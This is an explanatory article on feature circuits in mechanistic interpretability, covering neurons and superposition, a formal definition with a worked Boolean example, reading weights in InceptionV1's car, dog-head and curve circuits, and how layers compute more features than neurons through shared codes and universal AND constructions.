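# Feature circuits: neural network computation as features computed from earlier features

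## What is a feature circuit?

A feature circuit describes a neural network's computation as a series of steps in which each layer computes meaningful quantities, called features, from a few features of the layer before. In a network that classifies photographs, one feature might represent a wheel and another a car window, and a later feature representing a car might depend on those two. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out which algorithms trained networks run. A network's numerical settings already describe it completely, but large models have billions of them, and almost none is meaningful on its own.

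### Neurons, layers and networks

An artificial neuron is a small formula. It takes several numbers as inputs, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the products and then adds one more number, the bias. The total passes through a nonlinear function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs z₁ to zₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b, the neuron's output, or activation, is

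max(0, w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b).

The bias sets a threshold. A neuron with two inputs, weights of 1 and a bias of −1 outputs zero unless its inputs add up to more than 1. If each input is either 0 or 1, the neuron outputs 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes x₁ AND x₂. The ReLU is necessary because no weighted sum plus a constant gives the right output for all four input combinations.

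A layer is a group of neurons that share the same inputs, and its width is the number of neurons. The weights of a layer form a matrix with one row per neuron and one column per input. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) write a layer as ReLU(Az + b), where A is that matrix, z the list of inputs and b the list of biases. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a chain of such layers, each taking the previous layer's activations as its inputs. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. A training procedure called gradient descent sets the weights, starting from random values and changing them little by little to reduce the network's error on examples. The people who train a network therefore know what they trained it to do, but not which intermediate steps it learned.

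Language models use a larger design, the transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. Attention layers move information between tokens, so the vector for a pronoun can gain information about the noun it refers to. MLP layers process each token's vector separately. Every layer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. A late layer can therefore directly use what a much earlier layer computed, whereas a layer in a plain MLP receives only the output of the layer just before it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for example, the nodes of a transformer's computational graph are MLP blocks and attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer), and an edge means that one component reads what another wrote to the residual stream.

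### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

"Feature" has an older, less demanding meaning in machine learning. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) uses the word for the numbers that enter a layer, and *From Horner's rule to neural networks* (2026) uses it for any of the quantities that the last step combines into an answer. In either sense, a neuron's activation can be a feature even if no one can say what it stands for. Interpretability researchers usually reserve the word for a property of the input, or a quantity computed from it, that the network represents and uses.

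The term "feature" is hard to define precisely. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, considers three definitions. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it counts arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car as features just as much as cat and car. The second, any property that people can understand, is too narrow because a network that predicts how proteins fold may pick up chemical regularities that no chemist has noticed yet. The paper tentatively adopts the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and acknowledges that this definition is slightly circular.

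A feature doesn't have to correspond to a single neuron. Suppose a layer represents "this text is in French" by raising the activations of two neurons equally, and "this text mentions a dog" by raising the first and lowering the second by the same amount from their usual levels. Each neuron's activation then depends on both features, but the sum of the two activations tracks only French, and their difference tracks only the dog. Each feature has a direction in the space of activations, (1, 1) for French and (1, −1) for the dog, and the layer's activations are the sum of these directions, each scaled by the value of its feature. Elhage and colleagues consider this linear picture well supported, but not something to take for granted.

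Both neurons in the example are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a real polysemantic neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They looked for a visual property common to all three and found none. Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between features.

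The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network that stored five features in two dimensions, arranged like the corners of a regular pentagon. This overlap causes interference. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature adds about 0.31 of its value to the readout of each neighbour. A ReLU with a slightly negative bias can filter out small amounts of interference, provided that few features are active at the same time. When the five features were active on most inputs, the network stored only the two most important ones.

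A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. The French and dog features, for example, point at right angles to each other and fit into two dimensions, even though both neurons respond to both features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by the feature directions, which must overlap while still allowing a single decoder to recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

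### The formal definition

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) gives the general definition of a feature circuit. It treats each layer i of a d-layer MLP as producing a set of abstract features, Fᵢ, where F₀ is the set of input features. Each feature in Fᵢ is a specific function of a subset of the features in Fᵢ₋₁. The network's feature circuit is the sequence of these computations from layer 1 to layer d.

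Describing a feature circuit requires a dependency matrix and a function for each feature. The matrix has a row for each feature in Fᵢ, a column for each feature in Fᵢ₋₁, and a mark wherever the row's feature depends on the column's. The function, such as AND or OR, specifies how to compute the row's feature from the features marked in that row. The number of features has no fixed relation to the number of neurons. When a layer has fewer neurons than the circuit has features at that step, Adler and colleagues say that the layer computes in superposition.

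The definition requires only "a subset" of the earlier features, and a subset can be the whole set. Any MLP could therefore count as its own feature circuit, with every neuron treated as a feature that depends on all neurons of the previous layer through its weighted sum. The definition is informative about a network only if the subsets are small and the features mean something. Adler and colleagues add the size condition when they discuss how weights carry out the computation, where each feature is a function of "a small set" of earlier ones. Small subsets also make the rules easier to check, since a rule that combines two true-or-false features has four cases, while a rule that combines twenty has more than a million. The definition takes the features as given, so it does not resolve the uncertainty over what a feature is.

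### A worked example

Take the formula (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄), where each of the four inputs is 0 (false) or 1 (true). The circuit has four input features, two intermediate features and one output feature:

- F₀ = {x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄}
- F₁ = {a, b}, with a = x₁ AND x₂ and b = x₃ AND x₄
- F₂ = {y}, with y = a OR b

The dependency matrix for the first layer has two rows and four columns.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
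|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **b** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For the second layer it has a single row.

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **y** | 1 | 1 |

On the input 1, 1, 0, 0, the first layer gives a = 1 and b = 0, and the second gives y = 1, so the formula is true. On the input 1, 0, 1, 0, neither pair is complete, so a, b and y are all 0. Both inputs contain two ones, and the outputs differ only because a and b each depend on a specific pair.

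The matrices alone do not determine these answers. If we swap the functions, so that the formula becomes (x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₃ OR x₄), both matrices stay the same but the answers reverse. The input 1, 1, 0, 0 now makes the formula false, and 1, 0, 1, 0 makes it true.

Conversely, two different circuits can give identical answers. The original formula is logically equivalent to (x₁ OR x₃) AND (x₁ OR x₄) AND (x₂ OR x₃) AND (x₂ OR x₄), which is true on the same seven of the sixteen possible inputs. But the longer version has four intermediate features, none of which is a or b. Even a network's answers to all sixteen inputs are therefore not enough to tell which of the two circuits it computes.

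### The circuit and the network that approximates it

A feature circuit contains no weights and no neurons. It is an abstract computation, and an MLP is one way of carrying it out. For the example, the simplest MLP has two hidden neurons,

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x₃ + x₄ − 1),

and an output step that adds them and answers "true" if the total exceeds one half. On 1, 1, 0, 0 the hidden neurons give 1 and 0, the total is 1, and the answer is true. On 1, 0, 1, 0 both give 0, and the answer is false. On 1, 1, 1, 1 the total is 2, where the circuit has y = 1. The threshold makes the difference harmless, but it is a first sign that the numbers inside a network and the truth values of a circuit are separate things.

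Many other MLPs compute the same circuit. For example, multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten doesn't change the output. A network could also compute the feature a on several neurons and use some of them to help compute b. The small networks that Adler and colleagues trained computed "soft" ANDs of the form ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − c), where c is a learned number that need not equal 1. This is why they say that an MLP learns to approximate the underlying feature circuit.

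How good must the approximation be? Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, offer a standard for a single layer. Let v(x) be the layer's activations on input x, and let f(x) be a feature with value 0 or 1. The layer represents f with error ε if there is a fixed list of weights r such that

|r · v(x) − f(x)| < ε for every input x.

A single weighted sum recovers the feature to within ε for every input, no matter which other features are active. Interference from those features counts towards the error.

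A weaker standard would require only that the weighted sum be higher on every input with the feature than on any input without it. Hänni and colleagues found this insufficient for computation. The gap between the two groups of inputs may be arbitrarily small, so a further MLP layer may be unable to compute a usable AND of two such features. It can do so for features that meet the stricter standard. This matters especially for feature circuits because each layer computes its features from those of the previous layer.

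### Where the idea came from

Textbooks had long described deep networks as detecting a hierarchy of features. *Zoom In*, which Olah and colleagues published in March 2020 while at OpenAI, turned this into a claim about weights. It proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect them into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. A circuit in this sense is a part of the network's graph whose nodes are features, often fewer than a dozen, and whose edges are the original weights. The evidence came mostly from InceptionV1, where the researchers traced the connections of curve, dog-head and car detectors. They called all three claims speculative and their evidence for similarity across networks anecdotal.

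In one of Olah and colleagues' examples, InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, but in the next layer the network spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. They named this superposition. If features do not have their own neurons, researchers cannot simply use neurons as the nodes of a circuit.

Two years later, Elhage and colleagues suggested what the nodes might be. They proposed that the networks we observe may be "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks", in which each feature has its own neuron and doesn't interfere with the others. As partial support, they trained networks with 40 hidden neurons to output the absolute values of 100 numbers. Without sharing, each absolute value takes two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 numbers. When the inputs were zero often enough, the networks represented more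 features than they had neurons. These were small networks trained on synthetic data, and the researchers thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real networks.

The imagined larger network is already close to a feature circuit, but it lacked a statement of the functions that compute features from earlier ones. Theorists supplied one in 2024 using Boolean logic. Adler and Shavit treat the input to a layer as a list of active features and use a set of logical formulas to determine which features are active next. One "logical layer" may take one physical layer or several. Hänni and colleagues similarly consider layered circuits of logic gates with at most two inputs each, and ask how narrow an MLP can be and still emulate them. Both groups construct suitable weights mathematically, which shows that such networks can exist but not that gradient descent finds them.

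Adler, Alistarh and Shavit took up that question in 2025 with small trained networks, and gave the general definition as a framework for extending their analysis to deeper ones. Most of their evidence concerns a single hidden layer, so the definition covers much more than they tested. Later work in this line has also used small networks. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, again study networks that compute Boolean formulas, and describe the extension to larger models as a research program.

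### Whole-network and per-prompt circuits

The term "feature circuit" has two uses. In the 2025 definition, it means a circuit of the whole network that holds for every input. Researchers who study language models often mean a per-prompt circuit, a graph of the features that influenced one output on one input. *Circuit Tracing* produces such graphs for chosen prompts, after replacing the model's MLPs with a more interpretable component. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses the term this way: "we build a feature circuit for each prompt". The nodes in its graphs are input tokens, learned features and candidate outputs, and the edges measure how much each node contributed directly to the next. The procedure keeps the 4,096 most influential features, then prunes to the smallest graph that preserves 80% of the influence at the nodes and 95% at the edges.

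The four-variable formula shows the difference. On the input 1, 1, 0, 0 the active features are x₁, x₂, a and y, and a per-prompt circuit would run from x₁ and x₂ through a to y. The features x₃, x₄ and b are zero, so they would not appear. On 0, 0, 1, 1 the graph would share only y with the first. Neither graph shows the output for 1, 0, 1, 0. Adler and colleagues' main complaint about circuits extracted for single inputs is that they record which features influenced which on one occasion, but leave out both the dependence across all inputs and the function behind it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, advises using local attributions to generate hypotheses about a circuit, but not treating them as proof of one.

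Still, the two kinds of circuit can overlap. *Circuit Insights* (2025) compares them for one feature in layer 20 of the language model Gemma 2 2B, on the prompt "The team completed all". Two of the feature's strong connections to earlier features, in layers 16 and 18, appear in both the weights and the graph for that prompt. Other edges in the graph depend on the preceding words.

Per-prompt circuits also have a practical advantage, because they need only the features that are active on the prompt. A whole-network circuit would need every feature in the model, along with the function that computes each one. Adler and Shavit note that researchers had identified about twelve million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models, and thought the total was probably orders of magnitude higher.

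## What does a weight matrix show when each neuron stands for one feature?

The dependencies in a feature circuit are easiest to read when each neuron represents one feature. In a layer ReLU(Az + b), row j of the matrix A then gives the weight of each earlier feature in computing feature j, and column i shows which new features depend on feature i. If the irrelevant weights were all exactly zero, replacing each nonzero weight with a mark would turn A into the dependency matrix. In trained networks the irrelevant weights are rarely all zero, and even when they are, A leaves out part of the circuit.

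### Signs, sizes and biases

Suppose one layer has neurons for wheels, windows, fur and sky, and the next layer has a neuron for cars. With invented numbers, the car neuron's row and bias might be:

| | wheels | windows | fur | sky | bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **car** | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.01 | −1 |

If the wheels and windows neurons have an activation of 1 and the other two have 0, the total before the ReLU, called the pre-activation, is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. The car neuron fires, meaning its output is above zero. Wheels alone give −0.1, so the output is 0. Wheels, windows and fur together also give −0.1, because fur subtracts the 0.8 that windows add. Sky changes the total by only 0.01.

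An earlier feature raises the pre-activation if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. This holds because the earlier neuron's ReLU never outputs a negative number. Where activations can be negative, as in a transformer's residual stream, a negative activation times a negative weight raises the pre-activation. The bias determines how large the weighted sum of inputs must be before the neuron fires. When the pre-activation is already below zero, a negative weight doesn't change the output. For example, adding fur to an image with only wheels lowers the pre-activation from −0.1 to −0.9, but the output is 0 both times.

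A feature with a near-zero weight usually matters little, but many such features together may matter a great deal. Two hundred active inputs with weights of 0.01 add 2 to the total, more than wheels and windows combined. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021), a guide to reading the weights of image classifiers, recommends starting with the largest weights and acknowledges that many small ones remain. Voss and colleagues did not know how much the small weights contribute to the computation.

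### The same weights can compute different functions

As the previous section showed, a neuron with weights (1, 1) and a bias of −1 computes AND when its inputs are 0 or 1. Changing only the bias to 0 gives a neuron that fires whenever either input is on:

| x₁ | x₂ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The neuron with zero bias signals OR, although it outputs 2 instead of 1 when both inputs are on. Both neurons have the same weights and the same row in the dependency matrix. A neuron with these weights and a bias of −2 would never fire, so its output would depend on neither input even though both weights are 1.

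The same holds for longer rows. If a neuron has n inputs with weights of 1, a bias of 1 − k makes it fire when at least k inputs are on. With three inputs, the row of weights is (1, 1, 1) whether the neuron computes "any of them" (bias 0), "at least two" (bias −1) or "all three" (bias −2).

The weights and bias don't fully determine which logical function a neuron computes, because that also depends on the range of its inputs. If x₁ can reach 3, the supposed AND neuron outputs 2 when x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0. Activations in trained networks are seldom just 0 or 1, so calling a neuron an AND is a claim about the values its inputs take.

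Some functions need more than one neuron. "Exactly one of x₁ and x₂", known as XOR, requires x₁ to raise the output when x₂ is off and to lower it when x₂ is on. A single weight can't do both because it has only one sign. Two neurons can compute XOR if the next layer adds their outputs, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The first neuron fires only when x₁ is on and x₂ is off, and the second fires only in the reverse case.

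### Why the size of a weight does not measure dependence

Comparing the sizes of weights runs into a further problem. The rescaling mentioned in the previous section changes them without changing what the network computes. To see why it works for any positive factor, let a hidden neuron output h = ReLU(w · z + b), and let v be one of its outgoing weights, so that it passes vh to a neuron in the next layer. Now multiply w and b by a positive number a. Since ReLU(at) = a ReLU(t) for any positive a, the new output is

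ReLU(aw · z + ab) = a ReLU(w · z + b) = ah.

Dividing the outgoing weight by a gives (v/a) × ah = vh, as before. If we do this to all of the neuron's outgoing weights, nothing downstream changes. The step fails for negative a, because a ReLU treats positive and negative totals differently.

For the AND neuron with an outgoing weight of 1, rescaling by a = 10 gives incoming weights of (10, 10), a bias of −10 and an outgoing weight of 0.1. A researcher who counts only weights above 0.5 would find the outgoing connection in the original network but miss it in the rescaled one. Comparing weights within a single row can also mislead, because each earlier neuron may have its own scale. A weight of 0.3 from a neuron that often reaches 5 can matter more than a weight of 2 from a neuron that never exceeds 0.1.

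Multiplying each weight by the activation it acts on solves this. The product is the earlier neuron's contribution to the pre-activation. In the last example, the contributions are 1.5 and 0.2. Rescaling an earlier neuron multiplies its activation by a factor *a* and divides the weight by *a*, so its contribution stays the same. Rescaling the receiving neuron multiplies its bias and every contribution to it by the same factor, so their relative sizes don't change.

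*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) uses contributions to explain why particular images activate a neuron in InceptionV1. The researchers multiplied the previous layer's activations by the neuron's weights and visualized the result. This showed that the curves in the images were responsible, although many of the images that most strongly activate the neuron show clocks, which might suggest that it detects clocks. The method is exact up to the ReLU because the pre-activation is the sum of the contributions and the bias.

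But a contribution is specific to one input, so contributions have the same limits as per-prompt circuits. On a photograph without fur, the fur neuron contributes nothing to the car neuron, but the car neuron still depends on fur. When both of their inputs are on, the AND neuron and the OR neuron each receive contributions of 1 and 1, so the contributions don't distinguish the two functions. To compare dependencies across all inputs, researchers can average the sizes of contributions over many examples, or rescale every neuron to the same typical activation and compare weights. Either way, the result depends on the examples they choose.

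### Cars, dog heads and curves in InceptionV1

The first detailed attempts to read features from weights this way came from the work on InceptionV1 that Olah and colleagues introduced in *Zoom In*. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. The connection between two neurons is therefore a grid of numbers. Each number gives the effect on the later neuron when the earlier one fires at a particular position relative to it, so the weights show whether a feature matters and where it has to be.

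The car neuron, for example, draws on neurons in the previous layer that detect windows, wheels and car bodies. In the weight grids, the values for windows are higher at the top of the neuron's field of view, and those for wheels are higher at the bottom. Jumbled car parts would therefore activate it less than a car with its parts in the usual places.

Negative weights matter more in a circuit for dog heads, which spans four layers. Olah and colleagues found one pathway for heads facing left and another for heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other at each step, and at the end both have positive weights to neurons that respond to heads facing either way. The final step resembles an OR, but the earlier inhibition gives the circuit some properties of XOR. The researchers were surprised to find separate pathways, because the network could have combined eyes, fur and snouts regardless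 of their arrangement.

The most thorough case is the curve detectors, ten neurons in one layer that each respond to curves at a particular orientation. Their main inputs are simpler curve detectors and line detectors in the layer before. For an early and a later curve detector with the same orientation, the 5-by-5 grid of weights has large positive values arranged along a curve, with small negative or zero values around them. The early detector therefore excites the later one when it fires at successive points along that curve. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same curve. For later detectors with different preferred orientations, the pattern of weights is rotated to match.

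Reading the weights this way requires the neurons to be named correctly. Voss and colleagues compare naming neurons to naming the variables in a compiled computer program, since a weight between two unnamed neurons explains little. To check the name "curve detector", Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly they activated one of the neurons. *Curve Detectors* reports that images that activated it strongly nearly always contained curves of the right orientation. Strong activation was rare, since the neuron fired in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and its average pre-activation was about −200. When the researchers weighted each case by the strength of its activation, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and many of the images labelled as unrelated did contain faint curves.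 The evidence for the name is therefore strong for large activations but less clear for small ones.

A stricter test of the reading is to rebuild the circuit without copying its weights. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues set the weights of an artificial network by hand, using a short program to fill them in for hundreds of neurons over five layers. The program followed the steps from edges to lines and early curves to full curves. They then showed drawn curves to both networks, and the artificial neurons responded much like the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations.

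The artificial neurons are better evidence than a plausible diagram, because a wrong account of how the layers combine would probably have given them the wrong responses. They show that the steps the researchers identified are enough to detect curves, but the researchers may have missed some of what the original neurons do. The artificial neurons are also less robust to differences in colour and texture. The researchers expected to need a week to understand the curve family, but spent months on it.

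### Connecting layers that are not adjacent

A weight matrix only links neighbouring layers. To see how a feature depends on one two layers back, Voss and colleagues multiply the two matrices in between. If W₁ leads from the first layer to the second and W₂ from the second to the third, the product W₂W₁ has an entry, which they call an expanded weight, for each pair of neurons in the first and third layers. Each entry is the product of the two weights along a path through the second layer, summed over all such paths between the pair. Rescaling a neuron in the middle layer multiplies its incoming weights by a and its outgoing weights by 1/a, so the expanded weights don't change.

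Expanded weights can reveal a simpler pattern than the individual steps. One neuron in InceptionV1 detects black-and-white regions at the centre of its field of view. Its strongest inputs are several neurons that each distinguish black and white from colour, but their combined effect isn't obvious. Multiplying the weights through shows that together these inputs detect the absence of colour at the centre.

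The multiplication ignores the ReLUs in the middle layer. If all the neurons there stay active, this doesn't affect the result, because a ReLU leaves positive totals unchanged. If some switch on and off, the product includes paths through neurons that are inactive on a given input. For example, the XOR network's two hidden neurons have incoming weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and both have outgoing weights of 1. The expanded weight from x₁ to the output is therefore 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. The weight from x₂ is also 0, even though the output depends on both inputs.

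Voss and colleagues found such a cancellation in InceptionV1. Its boundary detectors respond to a change from fine to coarse texture in either direction. They receive input from neurons that each respond to one direction, and fine texture raises each neuron's total input on one side and lowers it on the other. The expanded weights add the two directions together, so the effects cancel and fine texture two layers back appears to have no influence, but it actually has a strong positive or negative influence, depending on the context. The researchers suggest calculating the influence for a particular image, or finding the largest influence that any input could produce.

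The curve weights involve a milder version of the same shortcut. Many of InceptionV1's connections pass through a narrow layer that compresses the previous layer's activations. Olah and colleagues multiplied through this layer to get their grids and noted that this ignores one ReLU. Because the artificial curve neurons worked, the omission probably did not mislead them much there, but the same shortcut may not be valid for other connections.

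### When a car feature runs through dog neurons

All these readings assume that each neuron represents only the feature it is named after. The car neuron does, but in the next layer InceptionV1 spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, an instance of superposition. The network had already separated cars from dogs one layer earlier, so a failure to tell them apart can't explain the mixture.

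Weights can mislead when a neuron responds to more than one feature. Suppose one neuron computes p = ReLU(poodle + car) and another computes q = ReLU(terrier + car), where each feature is 0 or 1. A later neuron computes ReLU(p + q − 1). A car alone makes p and q both 1, so the later neuron fires, while a poodle or a terrier alone leaves it at 0. In a set of photographs that rarely show both breeds together, it is therefore a car detector. But if we named p and q after the dogs, we would read its weights (1, 1) and bias of −1 as "poodle AND terrier".

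The weights in this example are correct, and anyone who knew how the three features were spread over the two neurons could interpret them, but the matrix doesn't list the features. A car adds 1 to both p and q, so its total effect on the later neuron's pre-activation is 2, which exceeds the threshold of 1. Each dog has an effect of only 1, which doesn't.

The curve detectors had a similar gap, since the ten neurons covered some orientations poorly. *Curve Detectors* attributed this partly to other neurons that respond to curves in two orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to these early layers. These are separate networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They revealed additional curve detectors that fill in gaps and are not apparent from individual neurons, and they split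 some polysemantic neurons into parts with a clearer meaning.

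## How can a layer compute more features than it has neurons?

A layer can compute more features than it has neurons by computing each feature on several neurons and using each neuron for many features. A group of neurons, rather than a single neuron, then identifies each feature, and there are far more possible groups than neurons. A layer of 1,000 neurons contains 499,500 pairs and about 3 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20. Features that share neurons interfere with each other, so the method works only if few features are active at once.

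### Feature channels

Adler and colleagues illustrate the idea with a layer that computes x₃ AND x₆, x₂ AND x₄, and x₇ AND x₉. The layer uses neurons 4 and 10 to compute x₃ AND x₆. In the weight matrix, the columns for x₃ and x₆ each have a 1 in rows 4 and 10 and a 0 everywhere else. Both neurons have a bias of −1, so each computes x₃ AND x₆ as ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1). The next layer can read the feature by averaging the two neurons' outputs.

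The set {4, 10} is the feature channel code for x₃ AND x₆. To build such a layer for any list of features:

1. Choose a set of neurons for each new feature.
2. Give every input of that feature a positive weight to all the neurons in its set.
3. Set the biases so that each of these neurons computes the feature, and let the next layer combine their outputs.

An input used by several features has weights to every neuron in those features' codes. If x₃ were also used to compute x₃ AND x₈, whose code is neurons 5 and 12, its column would have ones in rows 4, 5, 10 and 12. The code only determines which inputs reach the same neurons, and the function computed from them still depends on the biases.

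Using two neurons for one feature is wasteful unless other features use them too. In the example, the codes for x₂ AND x₄ and for x₇ AND x₉ share neuron 2. Suppose each code has two neurons. When x₂ and x₄ are on, neuron 2 outputs 1, so the average for x₇ AND x₉ is 0.5 instead of 0. This interference can also arise when neither AND is true. If x₂ and x₇ are on, neuron 2 receives 1 from each and fires, so both averages are 0.5. With codes of 20 neurons, the shared neuron would add only 0.05 to an average.

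The weights in this example are set by hand, although Adler and colleagues later found similar codes in small trained networks.

### How much do random codes overlap?

Adler and Shavit choose the codes at random. Suppose a layer has n neurons and each code consists of c of them. A neuron in one code belongs to another code with probability c/n, so two codes share c × c/n = c²/n neurons on average. With n = 1,000 and c = 20, the average is 0.4 neurons, and about two thirds of pairs share none.

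When a feature is true, each of its 20 neurons outputs 1, so their sum is 20. The feature adds only 0.4 on average to the sum for any other feature. If the next layer treats a feature as true when its sum exceeds 10, the average interference from one other feature is far too small to matter.

Some pairs of codes overlap much more than the average, though. 5,000 features form about 12.5 million pairs. We can expect about 290 of them to share five neurons and about 11 to share six, and there is roughly a one in four chance that some pair shares seven. When two features share six neurons, each gets interference of 6 whenever the other is true, which is 15 times the average.

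Interference also grows with the number of active features. Each additional true feature adds at least 0.4 on average to a false feature's sum, so 25 of them add at least 10 on average, which is the threshold.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove a condition that combines both limits. When features are stored as overlapping directions and read with a threshold of one half, the readout is always correct if the number of active features times the largest overlap (as a fraction of the signal) is below 1/2. With a largest overlap of six neurons out of 20, or 0.3, the condition guarantees a correct readout for only one active feature. If every overlap were equal to the average of 0.02, it would guarantee one for up to 24.

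The condition is conservative because it assumes that all active features overlap as much as possible with the same inactive one, which is rare in random codes. But even in typical cases, reliable recovery may require very few active features. In one of Borobia and colleagues' simulations, 65,536 features shared 256 dimensions. A threshold of 0.5 recovered the exact set of active features in at least 95% of trials only when no more than two were active. A threshold of 0.6 raised that limit to four.

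A code can have too few neurons or too many. Codes of two neurons overlap less on average than codes of 20, but among 5,000 random two-neuron codes, about 25 pairs would be identical, and the next layer couldn't distinguish the features in each pair. Codes of 500 neurons would almost certainly all differ, but two of them would share 250 neurons on average, half the signal. Adler and Shavit use codes whose size grows with the logarithm of the number of features.

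### Inputs that many features use

Feature channels work poorly for an input that belongs to many features. Suppose x₁ feeds 500 ANDs, each with its own 20-neuron code in the layer of 1,000. Together these codes cover almost every neuron, so x₁ brings almost the whole layer close to its firing threshold whenever it is on. Any other active input then makes the neurons it connects to fire, whether or not it forms an AND with x₁.

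Adler and Shavit call the number of outputs that depend on an input its feature influence. Their construction for m' ANDs uses feature channels for inputs that influence at most m'^(1/4) outputs (about 32 for a million ANDs). Each input with more influence gets one random code for all its ANDs, and the next layer reads the AND of two such inputs from the neurons their codes share. ANDs that combine a low-influence input with a high-influence one need a further method, which includes a separate gate that detects when two high-influence inputs are active. Adler and Shavit consider low influence the usual case in real networks.

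### Universal AND

Hänni and colleagues use one reusable code per input to compute every possible AND at once, a task they call universal AND. *Compressed Computation* (2025) states the task for m inputs with values 0 or 1, at most s of which are active. A single ReLU layer must produce activations from which a linear readout can recover xᵢ AND xⱼ for every pair of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, giving each pair its own neuron would take 499,500 neurons.

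In Hänni and colleagues' construction, each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs with weights of 1 and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two of its inputs are active. The readout for xᵢ AND xⱼ averages all the neurons that connect to both xᵢ and xⱼ.

As a rough example, take 10,000 neurons and let each connect to each of the 1,000 inputs with probability 0.05. A pair of inputs then has 10,000 × 0.05² = 25 neurons in common on average. If three inputs are active, the readout for xᵢ AND xⱼ depends on which ones they are:

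| Active inputs | Output of a neuron that connects to xᵢ and xⱼ | Average readout |
|---|---|---|
| xᵢ, xⱼ and one other | 1, or 2 if it also connects to the other | 1.05 |
| xᵢ and two others | 1 for each of the two others it connects to | 0.10 |
| three others | 0, unless it connects to at least two of them | 0.007 |

The true AND is easy to distinguish from the false ones, although the layer has only about one neuron for every 50 pairs. This depends on sparsity, meaning that few inputs are active at once. If xᵢ and 20 inputs other than xⱼ are active, a neuron shared by xᵢ and xⱼ connects to one of those 20 on average. The readout for the false AND of xᵢ and xⱼ then averages 1, as high as for a true AND with no other inputs active.

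The table gives averages, and individual pairs can do worse because each readout relies on only about 25 random neurons. The proof must keep the error below a chosen ε for every pair and every allowed input. For a fixed number of active inputs, Shi and colleagues give the required width as order log⁸ m/ε². This grows far more slowly than the number of pairs as m increases, but with a million inputs and base-2 logarithms, log⁸ m is already about 25 billion. The result shows that this kind of sharing is possible for large enough m, but it is of little use for estimating the size of a practical layer.

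That width assumes every input has its own coordinate. If the inputs are in superposition, as they would be in the middle of a network, the layer has to work with approximate versions of them, and the width rises to order √m/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

### Why errors need correcting between layers

The readouts in the table are close to 0 or 1 but not exact, and these small errors can add up in the next layer. A neuron that takes in 1,000 false ANDs, each with a readout of 0.007, receives a total of 7 from them, compared with about 1 from a true AND.

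ReLUs can remove such errors by rounding. For a readout t, the formula

2 ReLU(t − 1/4) − 2 ReLU(t − 3/4)

gives 0 whenever t is below 1/4 and 1 whenever it is above 3/4. It turns 0.10 into 0 and 1.05 into 1. But it takes two neurons, so applying it to every feature separately would use more neurons than giving each feature its own. The network has to do the rounding on shared neurons instead.

Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute ANDs with layers that correct errors. Each correction layer uses a random code and rounding to recover a cleaner version of the features. They state that a network with this design can emulate a circuit with w features per layer, at most k of them active, using order w^(2/3)k² neurons per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors. The network has twice as many layers as the circuit and is correct on all but a negligible fraction of the allowed inputs. Shi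 and colleagues describe the supporting argument as a proof sketch.

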